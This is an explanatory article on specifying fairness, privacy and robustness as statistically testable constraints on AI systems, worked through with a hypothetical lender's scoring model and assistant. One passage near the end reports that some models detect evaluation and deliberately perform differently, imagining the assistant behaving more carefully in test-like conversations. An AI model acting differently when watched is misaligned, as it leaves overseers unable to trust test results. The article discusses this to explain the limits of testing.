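# Specifying fairness, privacy and robustness as testable constraints on AI systems

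## From ethical principles to testable constraints

Organisations that use artificial intelligence commonly adopt ethical principles, such as that their systems should treat people fairly, respect privacy and work reliably. Engineers cannot test directly for "fair", so software teams increasingly restate such principles as constraints, which are limits that a system must keep within. A team can check a constraint before and after release, much as it checks that a web page loads quickly enough. But AI systems are usually stochastic, meaning that chance affects their output, so a limit on one tends to be a bound on a probability, a comparison between runs, or a property of the training procedure.

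*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) argues that fairness, privacy and robustness each amount to stability under some change, which makes them suitable to specify as testable constraints. Fairness requires that a system's behaviour stay the same when a protected trait changes, meaning a trait such as sex or race on which rules restrict unequal treatment. Privacy requires that training give much the same result whether or not any one person's data is included. Robustness requires that the system keep performing when its inputs or conditions of use shift. These requirements can conflict. For example, training for privacy adds random noise, which reduces accuracy, and the reduction may be largest for a group that the fairness requirement should protect.

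A hypothetical lender uses two AI systems. Its loan-scoring model uses the income, debts and repayment history in an application to compute a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves every application that scores above a fixed cut-off. Its assistant, built on a large language model, answers customers' questions in a chat window, looks up accounts and passes difficult conversations to staff.

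### Principle, metric, objective, constraint

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists the European principles for trustworthy AI, which require systems to prevent unfair bias, respect privacy and data protection, and be resilient, secure and reliable. None of these principles includes a number, so two honest people could disagree about whether the same lender complies.

The approval gap is a metric, a measurable quantity. If the lender approves 62 percent of men and 54 percent of women, the gap is 8 percentage points, but measuring it does not determine whether it is too large.

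"Reduce the gap" is an objective that gives a direction but doesn't specify how small the gap must be. Training adjusts a model to minimise some measure of error, L. An engineer who also cares about the gap, G, can minimise L + λG instead, where λ sets how much the gap counts. Under that formula, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh a wider gap.

"The gap must not exceed 5 points" is a constraint, and 5 points is its threshold. The engineer now minimises L subject to G ≤ 5, and no gain in accuracy can justify a larger gap. The drawback is that a gap of 4.9 points satisfies the constraint just as well as a gap of 1 point.

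| Property | Principle | Metric | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Be fair to applicants | Approval gap between groups | The gap must not exceed 5 points |
| Privacy | Protect applicants' data | How far one person's record can shift the probability of any result of training | The shift must not exceed a chosen factor |
| Robustness | Work reliably | Accuracy lost when an adversary alters the inputs | The loss must stay below 2 percent when no input value moves by more than 0.01 |

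The fairness and robustness limits in the table are examples from Harvard University's *Responsible Engineering*, a chapter of Reddi's textbook *Machine Learning Systems* (2026). Reddi adds that there is no universal threshold for acceptable disparity.

To make a constraint testable, the lender must fix not only a number but also which groups it compares, which applicants count and over what period. *Verifiable RAI Requirement*, a guideline on responsible AI (RAI) from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, states that every requirement needs acceptance criteria that a person or a machine can later check. It advises teams to revise or remove any requirement they cannot check. This is good discipline for a specification, but it can lead teams to remove values that still matter to customers. CSIRO partly acknowledges this problem when it notes that human-centred values are hard to quantify.

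Practice is often less orderly. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) draws on interviews to describe teams that look for bias in their data, design a remedy, and only then write the requirement. This order is understandable, because a team may not know at the outset what its data record about people. But a team that writes the requirement last can set the limit just loose enough for its existing model to pass.

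### Why a learned model rarely satisfies an invariant

An invariant is a property that must hold throughout a system's operation. In the lender's database, for example, every repayment must belong to a loan that exists. A programmer declares this rule once, and the database software rejects any entry that would break it, so the rule still holds after ten million entries. A single repayment without a loan would be enough to show that the rule had failed.

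The approval gap is different because it is a property of a population of decisions, so no single refusal breaks a 5-point limit. Nor did any programmer write code that keeps the gap small; the behaviour comes from numerical weights that the training procedure fitted to past data. A learned model can satisfy some invariants literally. For example, the loan score always lies between 0 and 1 because the last step of the calculation squeezes any number into that range. Such guarantees are easy to provide, but they concern the form of the output, while people mostly care about its content.

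"Never reveal another customer's balance" is an invariant for the lender's assistant, because one bad conversation would break it. A language model typically gives at least a tiny probability to every possible continuation, so the model alone cannot guarantee that the rule holds. The lender can put access controls around the model, or it can restate the rule as a bound, such as a disclosure in at most one conversation in 100,000. For a stochastic system, an invariant usually becomes a bound like this.

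### Where the randomness comes from

The assistant's replies depend on chance. For each next token (a word or part of one), the language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software uses these to draw one token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, examine the consequences when such a model can also act. Given the same message from the same customer, a support agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend a human colleague in a third. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes a run repeatable as long as the model, its input and the numerical environment also stay fixed, but a database entry can still change between runs. Even a repeatable run is only one draw, so the lender cannot learn from it how often other draws would go wrong.

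The loan-scoring model uses no randomness when it scores an application, but chance may have shaped it during training, where a seed typically sets the order in which the procedure works through the records. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured this effect by repeatedly adapting one speech-recognition model. Across six runs that differed only in the seed, the error rate on held-out recordings of the kind used in training varied by 0.04 percentage points, so an ordinary quality check would have found almost no difference between them. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points. When the researchers tested every combination of three seeds and three audio-compression settings, the seed accounted for 85.3 percent of the variation in their main measure of the gap between ethnic groups. For gender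 and age, compression mattered far more than the seed, and a larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's influence on most measures. The study covers a single family of speech models, so its numbers do not transfer to lending, but a lender that retrains its model every quarter still cannot assume that last quarter's fairness result holds.

Incoming data also vary, even when the model does not change. Suppose that in the long run the lender would approve 60 percent of men and 56 percent of women, a gap of 4 points. In a month with 1,000 applicants of each sex, random variation in who applies gives the observed gap a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The observed gap will therefore exceed 5 points in roughly one month out of three, even if nothing about the lender or its customers has changed. A recession or a new advertising campaign can also bring in different applicants,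 which engineers call distribution shift. According to Harvard University's chapter, accuracy for a minority group can then fall by more than 30 points while overall accuracy barely changes.

Even a model's arithmetic can vary between runs, because computers round, and the rounded sum of three numbers can depend on which two are added first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a language model received the same request 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, so that the software always chose the most probable token. The model gave 80 different replies. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was server load, which determines how many requests the machine processes together and therefore the order of the additions. Special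 routines that keep the order fixed made all 1,000 replies identical. In a separate speed test, these routines increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

Changes in a model's arithmetic usually have little effect on its yes-or-no decisions. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) changed only the arithmetic and kept the model, the records and the cut-off fixed. On two graphics processors, a faster and coarser number format flipped 41 and 39 of one language model's 204,204 decisions, and it changed no pass or fail in the fairness tests they had specified beforehand. A set-up that also rounded the model's weights, tested on a larger model, had a bigger effect. On a task of classifying people's employment status, it narrowed the gap between men and women from 5.67 points to 4.17, which turned a fail into a pass under a 5-point limit. The pass is no evidence of a fairer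 model, because the limit lay within sampling error and the share of people selected also rose from 45 to 54 percent. But the change does show that an audit with a result near its threshold should record the computing set-up along with the model's name.

### What it means to verify a learned model

Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gave the problem a compact form. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, starts from the notation of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs:

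M ⊨ P

The program M satisfies the property P. For instance, M never reaches a deadlock, a state in which its parts wait for one another for ever. Many programs depend on their surroundings, so traditional verification often adds an environment E:

E, M ⊨ P

A proof about a device driver, for example, rests on assumptions about the operating system. This form still serves for a whole system with a learned part inside it, such as a self-driving car in traffic. For the learned model itself, Wing proposes a different extension:

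D, M ⊨ P

Here D consists of the data that engineers use to train and test the model and the unseen data that the model will receive after deployment. P may now involve probabilities, as the approval gap does.

For the lender, M is the loan-scoring model, P is "the gap does not exceed 5 points", and D might be "applications from a population like last year's". A change in D can make the claim false even if M stays the same. Nor should anyone require P under every conceivable D, since every useful scoring model would show a huge gap on a pool of prosperous men and insolvent women. The engineer therefore has to describe the class of populations over which the limit should hold. Wing notes that this may be circular, because the assumptions about unseen data are likely to be the same ones used to build the model. Wing suggests checking the description of D with separate statistical methods, or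 starting with a description simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, gives one exact form for a probabilistic P. The engineer writes a contract with an assumption and a guarantee, and wants to know the probability that a run satisfies it. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. The lender might assume that the account database responds, guarantee that the assistant quotes the right balance, and require a probability of at least 0.999.

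Under this definition, a run in which the database fails counts as a success, because the contract applies only when the database works. If the database failed in half of all runs and the assistant erred in one in 500 of the rest, the contract would hold with probability 0.999, although the assistant's success rate when the database worked was 0.998. The lender therefore also needs to know how often the database works.

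### The proposal to enforce principles at release

The boldest version of the constraint approach appears in the second volume of Reddi's textbook, *Machine Learning Systems at Scale* (2026). In the chapter *Responsible Engineering*, Reddi proposes making ethical principles "hard engineering invariants" in the release pipeline, the series of automatic checks that a new version must pass before it reaches users. Reddi argues that if the pipeline blocks a release over a memory leak, it should also block one over a 15 percent drop in accuracy for elderly users. This means "treating a demographic bias exactly as we would treat a fatal software exception", an error that halts the program.

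The best reason for the proposal is that an automatic check on every version would at least alert engineers to a problem while they can still change the data and the training. An ethics review of a finished model can do little except accept or reject it. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on about ten years of mostly male résumés, discovered that it penalised the word "women's", and abandoned it after about two years of failed repairs.

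The comparison with a fatal exception is harder to defend, and Reddi does not use it consistently. In the first volume, Reddi concedes that responsible properties "resist simple formalization" and that definitions of fairness conflict. In the second, Reddi compares fairness limits to latency budgets, which are trade-offs that stakeholders choose and the system enforces, but also describes responsible AI as defining the objective function. A release pipeline would have to handle an invariant, a negotiated budget and an objective differently.

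The latency budget is the most useful of the three. Engineers commonly set a limit such as answering 99 percent of requests within 200 milliseconds. A single slow reply doesn't violate that limit, but a release fails the check if too many replies are slow. Conventional software teams thus already enforce statistical limits, and a fairness constraint needs no stronger notion of "invariant" than theirs. However, fairness tests often have much less data. A busy server produces millions of timings a day, whereas a test set of 1,000 people contains about ten members of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. A pass or fail result based on ten people needs careful statistical treatment.

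### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its stated requirement, from validation, which establishes that the requirement was the right one. Suppose the lender approves 60 percent of men by score and 60 percent of women by drawing lots. The approval gap is zero, so the system passes the 5-point constraint. Yet many women who would have repaid are refused, while others receive loans they cannot repay. Measuring the gap more accurately would not reveal this fault, because the lender chose the wrong thing to measure.

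Optum, a health-care company, built an algorithm that used the cost of past treatment as a proxy for medical need when selecting patients for extra care. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm ranked them as healthier. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. According to Harvard University's chapter, correcting the proxy would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Safety engineers can partly guard against such errors because they derive each constraint from a hazard, a system state that can lead to a loss, and can ask whether the constraint prevents that hazard.

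For systems like the lender's assistant, even writing down the intended requirement correctly is hard. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language kept the meaning. If a translation changes the meaning, a verifier can correctly prove that the agent meets a requirement nobody intended.

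## What a test can show when outputs are random

A requirement can express exactly what the lender wants and still be impossible to test. A test of a stochastic system shows only a sample of its behaviour, so the lender needs a rule for reaching a verdict from that sample. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes the difficulty for agents, which are systems that let a language model choose and carry out actions. An ordinary software test compares one output with one expected answer, but an agent's correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that several answers may be acceptable. The paper also reports that only about 7 to 8 percent of tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, privacy and performance.

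### The parts of a complete constraint

Suppose the lender worries that a trivial difference in declared income could change the loan score a lot. A complete constraint might say that, for at least 99 percent of applications like last year's, changing the declared income by 1 percent or less must change the score by no more than 0.02, and that a test must establish this with 95 percent confidence.

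| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Change in the score | One engineer compares scores, another compares decisions, and they reach different results |
| Population or input set | Applications like last year's, with income altered by up to 1 percent | A team can test only wealthy applicants, whose scores barely move |
| Threshold | 0.02 | Nobody can say which changes are too large |
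| Tolerated violation rate | 1 percent | One exception among millions breaks the rule, and no sample can exclude it |
| Required confidence | 95 percent | A team can try ten applications, see no violation and declare success |

The danger in the last row is that a model breaking the 0.02 limit for 5 percent of applications, five times the tolerated rate, would complete ten trials without a violation about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

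The threshold is easy to confuse with the tolerated violation rate. Here the threshold determines whether a single application counts as a violation, and the rate limits the share of applications that may be violations. The approval gap needs only a threshold, because the 5-point limit already applies to a whole population of decisions. A separate violation rate would make sense only if the lender wanted the limit to hold in, say, eleven months out of twelve.

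### Four forms of constraint

The evidence that a test needs depends on what the constraint describes.

| Form | Example | What a test examines |
|---|---|---|
| Property of one output | A reply must not contain another customer's balance | Single replies |
| Relation between two runs | A 1 percent change in income must barely move the score (robustness) | Pairs of scores |
| Property of a population | The approval gap must not exceed 5 points (group fairness) | A sample of decisions from each group |
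| Property of the training procedure | One person's record must have little effect on the probability of any training result (differential privacy) | The procedure's design, or the results of training with and without the record |

A single leaked balance disproves the claim that the assistant never leaks, but it doesn't show whether the assistant keeps to at most one disclosure in 100,000 conversations. That limit applies to the rate across many conversations, so the lender needs a much larger test.

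Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, uses lending to explain relations between runs of a model. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" is a property of one run. A tester needs two runs to check that a refused applicant would still be refused with a lower income, because each decision could look reasonable by itself. In Nomos, a language Enişer built for writing such relations, the user specifies how the inputs relate, supplies code that calls the model, and specifies how the outputs must relate. The software then generates inputs and searches for violations. In one example, it adds one to ten felonies to a person's criminal record and checks that the predicted risk of reoffending does not fall.

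Relations are convenient to test because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, such as whether a loan applicant would have repaid. But a useless model can still pass. For example, a model that refuses every applicant satisfies the relation that a fall in income should never turn a refusal into an approval.

When outputs are random, two runs may differ even on identical inputs, which makes test results harder to compare. Enişer tests a model trained to land a spacecraft in a computer game where the engines fire with some randomness. The model plays ten games from one starting position and ten from an easier version with a lower surface, which gives the craft more time. The test uses the same ten random seeds for both versions and requires at least as many successful landings in the easier one. Reusing the seeds prevents bad luck from making the easier version harder. A lender that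 rents its language model from another company may be unable to control the seed, and would then have to compare success rates over many runs.

Unlike fairness and robustness, differential privacy can't be checked by examining only the finished model. The constraint limits how much the probabilities of different training results can depend on any one person's record, and a single result doesn't show those probabilities. For example, a program that ignores its data and always prints "applicant 4,071 defaulted" leaks nothing, even if the statement is true, because it would print the same words if that applicant's record were missing.

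### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Suppose the lender tests its 5-point limit on 500 men and 500 women, and the model approves 50 percent of the men and 42 percent of the women. The observed gap is 8 points, which seems to be a clear violation. But another 1,000 applicants would have given a somewhat different gap, and the standard error estimates how much such results typically vary:

√(0.50 × 0.50/500 + 0.42 × 0.58/500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

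A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed value, so here it runs from about 2 to 14 points. The 95 percent is roughly the share of intervals that would contain the true gap if the lender repeated the whole test many times.

The model passes if the whole interval is at or below the 5-point limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes values on both sides of the limit, as it does here, the test is inconclusive. With 5,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 10 points, and the model would fail.

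The number of applicants needed rises steeply as the gap approaches the limit. If the observed gap stays at 8 points, about 2,100 applicants per group are enough for a fail. If it is 6 points, which is 1 point above the limit instead of 3, the lender needs about nine times as many, or 19,000 per group. Adding applicants from only the larger group helps little. With 10,000 men and still 500 women, the interval for the original 8-point gap would run from 3.6 to 12.4 points, and the test would remain inconclusive.

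*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, defines the same three verdicts for success rates. Each test specifies a number of runs and separate limits on the probability of failing a good agent and the probability of passing a bad one. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent must succeed at least 85 percent of the time and succeeds in 90 percent of its test runs. The interval extends from about 79 to 96 percent after 50 runs and from about 83 to 95 percent after 100, so both tests are inconclusive. The agent passes at 200 runs, when the lower end of the interval is just above 85 percent.

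Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples than the simple formula above. If all 50 runs succeed, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width at 100 percent, as though the true success rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval runs from about 93 to 100 percent.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the simpler method of running the agent 10 to 50 times and comparing the raw success rate with a threshold. For a task that should succeed 90 percent of the time, it sets the threshold at 80 percent to allow for sampling variation. This method requires few runs and is better than a single run. But an agent with a true success rate of 75 percent has about a 53 percent chance of reaching 80 percent in ten runs, and it would then receive the same "pass" as a much better agent. With an inconclusive verdict, the team at least knows that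 it has to gather more data or decide, as part of its release policy, who bears the risk.

### When a test finds no failures

For safety-critical tasks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires every run to succeed. That is stricter, but it doesn't establish how much a series of runs without failures proves. An agent that fails on average once in 100 runs has about a 60 percent chance of completing 50 runs without a failure.

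The calculation behind that figure also gives a general rule. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

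p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be less than 5 percent. Three hundred runs without a failure therefore support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. At 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

Testing the lender's limit of one disclosure in 100,000 conversations would require about 300,000 conversations without a leak. If one leak occurs, the lender needs about 470,000 conversations in total, with no second leak. The lender must also check every conversation for leaks. If it uses another language model to do this, and that model wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 300,000 harmless conversations with one reply each will produce about 300 false reports.

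*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, states the principle as "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". In one test, the researchers checked whether their evaluator would report a signal where none existed, and it did so for none of 20 components. The exact upper limit on the rate of false signals is 13.9 percent, slightly below the 15 percent given by the 3/n approximation. Because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20 percent in advance, the verdict was "safety confirmed", although the true rate could still have been about one in seven. Counting each component separately in each test regime gave 54 cases and an upper limit of 5.4 percent. The researchers were right to treat this lower figure only as a description, because repeated observations of the same component aren't independent.

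How much a clean result, one with no harmful replies, should change anyone's mind depends on which failure rates are being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model's rate of harmful replies, one half the other, using a benchmark the size of AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A clean result is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent. Even a result with one harmful reply would favour the lower rate, since a 1 percent rate should produce about five. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent, so it is hardly evidence for the lower of those two rates.

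Larger benchmarks help only up to a point. Kaur calculates that in a test of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result less than doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The lender's limit is below that. Kaur concludes that claims about such rare harms need other kinds of evidence. For the lender, the obvious kind is an access control whose code engineers can inspect.

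A skilled attack can also provide far more evidence than a random prompt. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would when the choice is between failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. If the campaign succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure would be no evidence either way.

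### Stopping a test early

A fixed sample wastes money when the answer becomes clear early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets a tester check the results after every run and stop once they favour one hypothesis strongly enough. A tester could use this method on the lender's assistant.

1. The lender chooses two success rates to tell apart, such as 90 percent (acceptable) and 80 percent (unacceptable).
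2. It chooses the error rates it will accept: a 5 percent chance of failing an assistant that succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance of passing one that succeeds 80 percent of the time.
3. It starts a running total at zero. After each success it adds ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ −0.118, and after each failure it adds ln(0.20/0.10) ≈ +0.693. The total measures how strongly the results so far favour 80 percent over 90.
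4. It passes the assistant if the total reaches ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25 and fails it if the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ +2.89. Otherwise it runs another conversation.

Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row are enough for a fail. One failure cancels out about six successes. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true success rate is either 90 or 80 percent, compared with roughly 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. If the true rate is about 85 percent, the running total tends not to drift toward a pass or a fail, and the average rises to about 80 runs. The test has no maximum number of runs, so a team with a limited budget should set one in advance and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it.

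Bhardwaj tried the method on real agents, using five language models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks. The study's 7,605 runs cost $227 in total. In the comparison of testing methods, sequential tests stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, and the average cost of a check fell from about 29 cents to 6.

These savings come from an unusually easy case. The success rate was 100 percent for every model and task, so the running total moved by the same amount each time and the test always stopped at the same point. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more runs. The success rate also never fell, so the experiment does not show that 22 runs would detect that an agent had become worse.

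Bhardwaj also compared "fingerprints" of the agents' behaviour, such as how many tokens they used and how many steps they took. With sequential testing, this comparison detected behavioural changes 86 percent of the time, while the pass-or-fail tests detected none. Such changes may be a useful early warning, but an agent can write longer replies without breaking any constraint. A further method reused recorded runs, so it needed no new ones. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the method cannot fully test a new version, which has no recordings yet.

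Unlike Wald's stopping limits, ordinary confidence intervals are not designed for continual checking. If a team checks the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, a nominal error rate of 5 percent rises to about 14 percent. The same problem affects any monitor that repeats an ordinary test every day.

### Testing many constraints at once

A real system has many constraints. Suppose the lender tests 20 of them, its system satisfies them all, and each test independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one is 64 percent.

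The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a permitted rate of 5 percent, each test may raise a false alarm only 0.25 percent of the time. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent, even if the tests are not independent. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which gives the same protection and misses fewer real violations. It ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the system only just met the constraint. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/20, the next at most 0.05/19, and so on. The method declares violations in that order and stops at the first p-value above its limit.

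A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests widens each confidence interval by about half, so the lender needs about 2.4 times as many applicants for the same precision. With 5,000 applicants per group, the corrected interval for the approval gap would run from just under 5 points to 11, and the result, which was a failure before the correction, would again be inconclusive.

The correction reduces false alarms, which waste the lender's time, but false passes are the greater risk to customers. If the lender requires all 20 tests to pass, a system that violates one constraint can be approved only if the test for that constraint gives a false pass. The chance of approval is therefore no greater than that test's false-pass rate, so no correction is needed when every test must pass. However, this requirement can reject many good systems. If each test independently has a 90 percent chance of passing a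 good system, the system will pass all 20 only 12 percent of the time.

A false pass becomes more likely when the lender tests many models and keeps whichever one passes. If 20 models all violate a limit slightly, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The lender can reduce this risk by retesting the chosen model on applications it did not use to make the choice.

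### What the sample represents

Every calculation so far assumes that the test runs are independent draws from the population named in the constraint. But a provider may store its replies and return the same one to a repeated question, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. A provider may also update its model during a test. Bhardwaj lists both as threats and suggests varying the random seed and keeping tests short.

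Even when a model is perfectly stable, testers must decide what counts as a new trial. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. An estimate of generalised accuracy has a wider confidence interval because it must allow for the choice of questions. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

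Suppose the lender asks its assistant 50 questions 20 times each and sees no failure. If all 1,000 runs are independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate. But if the assistant either always or never fails on a given question, the repetitions add nothing, so the lender has only 50 independent trials and the limit rises to about 6 percent. Most cases fall between these extremes, and NIST recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two reasoning tasks, but on one of them answers to the same question were more consistent and performance varied more between questions. A tester would learn more from new questions on that task, while repeated runs would be relatively more useful on the other.

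What a test can show depends as much on which conversations it samples as on how many. A test on 300,000 ordinary conversations may show that customers rarely receive another person's balance by accident, but it gives little evidence of whether a fraudster could extract one by trying for an afternoon. Kaur points out that a harm rate always depends on how testers choose the prompts, what attacks they consider and how they score the replies, as well as on the model. A stricter judge can raise the rate without any change to the model.

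Finally, a model may have learned to do well on the test itself. Kaur notes that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and deliberately perform differently. If the lender's assistant behaved more carefully whenever a conversation looked like a test, a million test conversations would give a precise estimate of how often it leaks data during tests, but that estimate could be too low for real use.

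## Fairness constraints on decisions

A limit on the approval gap is only one way to specify fairness, and the same decisions can be fair under one definition and unfair under another. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that a fairness requirement specify the people and traits it protects, the definition that applies, and the attributes the lender may use even if they lead to unequal results.

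### Five definitions

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans, and the lender knows who would repay, even among the people it refuses.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 200 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 50 |
| Would default, approved | 100 | 50 |
| Would default, refused | 400 | 700 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

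P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

The lender approves 50 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, so it violates this requirement. The formula does not include repayment, so it permits the earlier example of scoring men and drawing lots for women, which the other three group measures forbid.

A practical constraint allows some difference between groups' approval rates, and engineers can limit either the gap in percentage points or the ratio. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) uses a ratio, requiring the minority's approval rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the majority's, such as 0.8. The two kinds of limit can give opposite results. Approval rates of 10 and 6 percent satisfy a 5-point limit but fail the 0.8 requirement with a ratio of 0.6, while rates of 90 and 80 percent violate the 5-point limit but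 pass with a ratio of 0.89.

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

A lender satisfies equal opportunity if it approves the same share of people who would repay in each group. For example, a lender that approves 400 of 500 such people in group A and 200 of 250 in group B satisfies it, because both rates are 80 percent. Overall approval rates can still differ when repayment rates differ, and the constraint does not limit how the lender treats people who would default.

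Equalised odds adds that second requirement:

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

Here the lender fails equalised odds because it approves 20 percent of the people in group A who would default, but only 6.7 percent of those in group B. It could comply by approving 150 people in group B who would default, instead of 50. But then 43 percent of group B's borrowers would default, compared with 20 percent of group A's.

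Predictive parity forbids it, because it requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

In the table, both figures are 80 percent. The lender could also reach 80 percent in group B by approving just 50 people, of whom 40 would repay, and refusing the other 210 who would repay, but equal opportunity rules that out.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, define it for a decision h and any two applicants x and x′:

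if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every feature i, then h(x) = h(x′)

Each δᵢ specifies how far two people may differ on a feature, such as income, and still count as similar. This definition permits the 25-point approval gap in the table if the groups differ in relevant ways. It forbids a lottery, which would give different decisions to people with identical applications. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that individual fairness is a relation between two runs of the system.

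Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions, and two applicants count as similar if their incomes differ by $1,000 or less and everything else is the same. Under the formula, someone earning $20,000 must receive the same decision as someone earning $21,000, who must receive the same decision as someone earning $22,000, and so on up to $200,000. The model can therefore satisfy the constraint everywhere only if income never changes a decision.

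The lender can escape this by applying the constraint to the score f instead of the decision:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ λ × d(x, x′)

where d measures how different two applicants are and λ limits how fast the score may change. Or it can set every δᵢ to zero except the one for the protected trait, so that a decision must stay the same when only that trait changes.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, point out that any model satisfies that last version if it never receives the trait as an input. Other features can still act as proxies for the trait. Ramadan and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which Amazon's software excluded some Black neighbourhoods from free delivery, although it did not use customers' ethnicity. They also describe a bank in which one component lawfully uses nationality to estimate the risk of money laundering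 and passes its risk score to a second component that sets credit limits. An engineer testing only the second component could not vary nationality, because that component receives only the score.

A more demanding test changes a protected trait along with whatever depends on it. Akash and colleagues tested a small hiring program that uses only an applicant's college rank and years of experience, so changing ethnicity alone could never alter its decisions. But in the population they simulated, ethnicity influenced which college people attended, so they adjusted the college rank as well. The decision then changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants. This result depends heavily on the assumption that ethnicity influences which college people attend.

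### Why the group measures conflict

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, had unequal error rates for Black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the program satisfied predictive parity. A short calculation shows why both claims could be true.

Four quantities describe the lender's decisions in one group. The base rate, p, is the share of applicants who would repay. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of approved applicants who would repay. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of would-be repayers the lender refuses, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of would-be defaulters it approves.

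1. Of n applicants, pn would repay, and the lender approves pn × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every approved applicant who would repay, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved applicants who would default.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of approved defaulters. Dividing by (1 − p)n, the number of applicants who would default, gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

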